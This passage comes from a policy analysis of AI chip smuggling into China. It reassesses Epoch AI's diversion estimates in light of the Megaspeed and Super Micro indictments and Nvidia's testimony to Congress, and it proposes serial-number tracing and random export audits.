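- Share of chips detected: (60,000 + 2,000) ÷ 200,000 = 31 percent

So 25 percent of chips is plausible even if almost every small dealer goes unnoticed.

A single detection rate also gives unreliable estimates when two cases make up nearly 90 percent of the list's total. If prosecutors had missed the Super Micro scheme, that total would have been half as large and the diversion estimate would have fallen by about half too, even though just as many chips would have reached China. An estimate built this way tends to be too low while a giant scheme is still hidden and too high soon after one is exposed.

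The eight months since April are a very weak test of whether a few giant schemes still hide hundreds of thousands of H100e. Earthmade's roughly 8,500 chips would add about 3 percent to Epoch AI's list. If much larger schemes remained, another might have come to light by now, but the Super Micro case took about two years to become public.

### Whether Epoch AI counted some chips twice

In April, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed as separate from Company-1, the front company in the Super Micro indictment. This was reasonable because news reports said that Megaspeed bought from Nvidia directly and from Aivres, which suggested that Super Micro was not its supplier.

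The December indictment makes that less certain. It alleges that Shao paid for servers meant for Megaspeed and conspired with Wally Liaw and Steven Chang, the men already charged over Company-1. Oreskovic reads this as a link between the two cases.

A link between the companies doesn't prove that Epoch AI counted any chip twice. Its Megaspeed figure is the difference between what Megaspeed imported and what Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. If Company-1 bought a server for Megaspeed's customers and sent it straight to China, Megaspeed never imported it, so the server appears only in the Super Micro total. A server could be counted twice only if it passed through Company-1, entered Megaspeed's import records, and then went missing.

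The size of the possible overlap is also unclear. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) puts the number of servers in the case against Shao at more than 1,000. A thousand eight-chip B200 servers would supply about 20,000 H100e, or 7 percent of Epoch AI's list. At the other extreme, all of Megaspeed's missing chips might already be in the Super Micro total. The effect would be roughly:

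- List of allegations: 282,000 − 111,000 = 171,000 H100e
- Diversion estimate: 530,000 × (136,000 ÷ 191,000) = 377,000
- Combined estimate, with an assumed 60 percent weight on diversion: 660,000 − 0.6 × 153,000 = about 570,000

The combined figure falls by only about 14 percent because Epoch AI had allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing. Even complete double counting would therefore leave the estimate well inside the published interval.

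It would weaken a separate claim more. Epoch AI considers it "almost certain" that more than 300,000 H100e reached China, because the allegations alone come close to that number. If the list really totals nearer 170,000, and some of those allegations are exaggerated, the true total could plausibly be under 300,000.

The indictment could also mean that Epoch AI's count is too low. Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide who the servers were for, and some of those orders may be missing from both totals. The Justice Department alleges that the conspirators diverted "significant quantities" of technology, but trial evidence will have to show how many servers each company handled.

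### Nvidia's denials

For most of this period Nvidia, which had the best sales records, said that the problem barely existed. In May 2025, during a public dispute with the AI company Anthropic over export controls, it dismissed Anthropic's accounts of smuggling as "tall tales", according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026). Jensen Huang also said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

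Nvidia says it blocked Megaspeed in June 2025. The block doesn't strictly contradict the denials, because a company can stop selling to a customer as a precaution, without proof of wrongdoing. But the block is hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that there was nothing to look into.

Huang changed his position under oath on December 1, 2026, in a closed interview with two House committees. He came with a prepared statement that Megaspeed had not diverted chips "to the best of my knowledge". Gioino quotes Representative Gregory Meeks as saying that, by the end of the day, Huang agreed that some Nvidia chips had gone to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary from the committee's Republican majority, describes a weaker concession, in which Huang said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them,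 but refused to say whether he stood by his earlier remarks. Two days after the interview, he told the Senate plainly that he believed smuggling was happening.

Mollman and Feldman report that he still maintains Nvidia didn't knowingly sell to anyone who was diverting chips. Oreskovic reports that he told senators the leaks probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer".

That explanation is plausible for many cases, and it shows why the earlier denials deserved little weight. Nvidia mostly saw its direct customers and the sites they chose to show its staff, so finding no evidence of diversion there revealed very little about later resales. The explanation is less plausible for Megaspeed, which reportedly bought directly from Nvidia.

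The admission doesn't show how large the trade was. According to the committee's summary, Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped. Nvidia's records should show how many it sold, and Commerce asked for them in May 2025.

### What would narrow the range

Those records are probably the quickest way to improve the estimates. If investigators matched the serial numbers of everything Megaspeed bought against what inspectors found, they could replace a range of 0 to 50,000 missing chips with a much firmer number. They could also check whether any missing serial numbers belong to servers that Company-1 ordered, which would show whether any chips have been counted twice. Liaw's trial may reveal how many of the servers in that case reached China.

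Serial numbers could also provide a direct measurement of the detection rate. Suppose investigators obtained the serial numbers of 200 restricted chips on sale in China, from photographs or test purchases, and Nvidia traced them to their first buyers. If 50 of the 200 came from schemes that were already known, the detection rate would be about 25 percent:

- Estimate: 50 ÷ 200 = 25 percent
- 95 percent interval: about 19 to 31 percent
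- Diversion estimate: 132,500 ÷ 0.31 = 430,000 to 132,500 ÷ 0.19 = 700,000 H100e

That would be much narrower than any range available now, but the sample would have to be reasonably representative. Chips that dealers advertise online may come from small suppliers, while the largest schemes may sell privately to companies that never post photographs. Sellers may also hide or remove serial numbers.

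A random audit of exported chips would not depend on evidence from the Chinese market. BIS could choose 1,000 chips at random from those sold to buyers in Southeast Asia and ask the owners to show where they are. If 50 were missing, the estimated missing share would be 5 percent, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. Out of a million exported chips, that would mean 36,000 to 64,000 missing. Inspectors would have to follow up on each missing chip in the sample, because some would have broken or been moved lawfully. BIS would first need a register of exported chips to sample from.

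CNAS notes that location checks would produce similar data as a side effect, because each chip that stopped responding would have a serial number and a known first buyer. These methods would work much better for chips sold from now on than for the 2024 and 2025 shipments covered by Epoch AI's estimate. Many of those chips were H100s and H200s that nobody registered, and their current owners have no reason to come forward.
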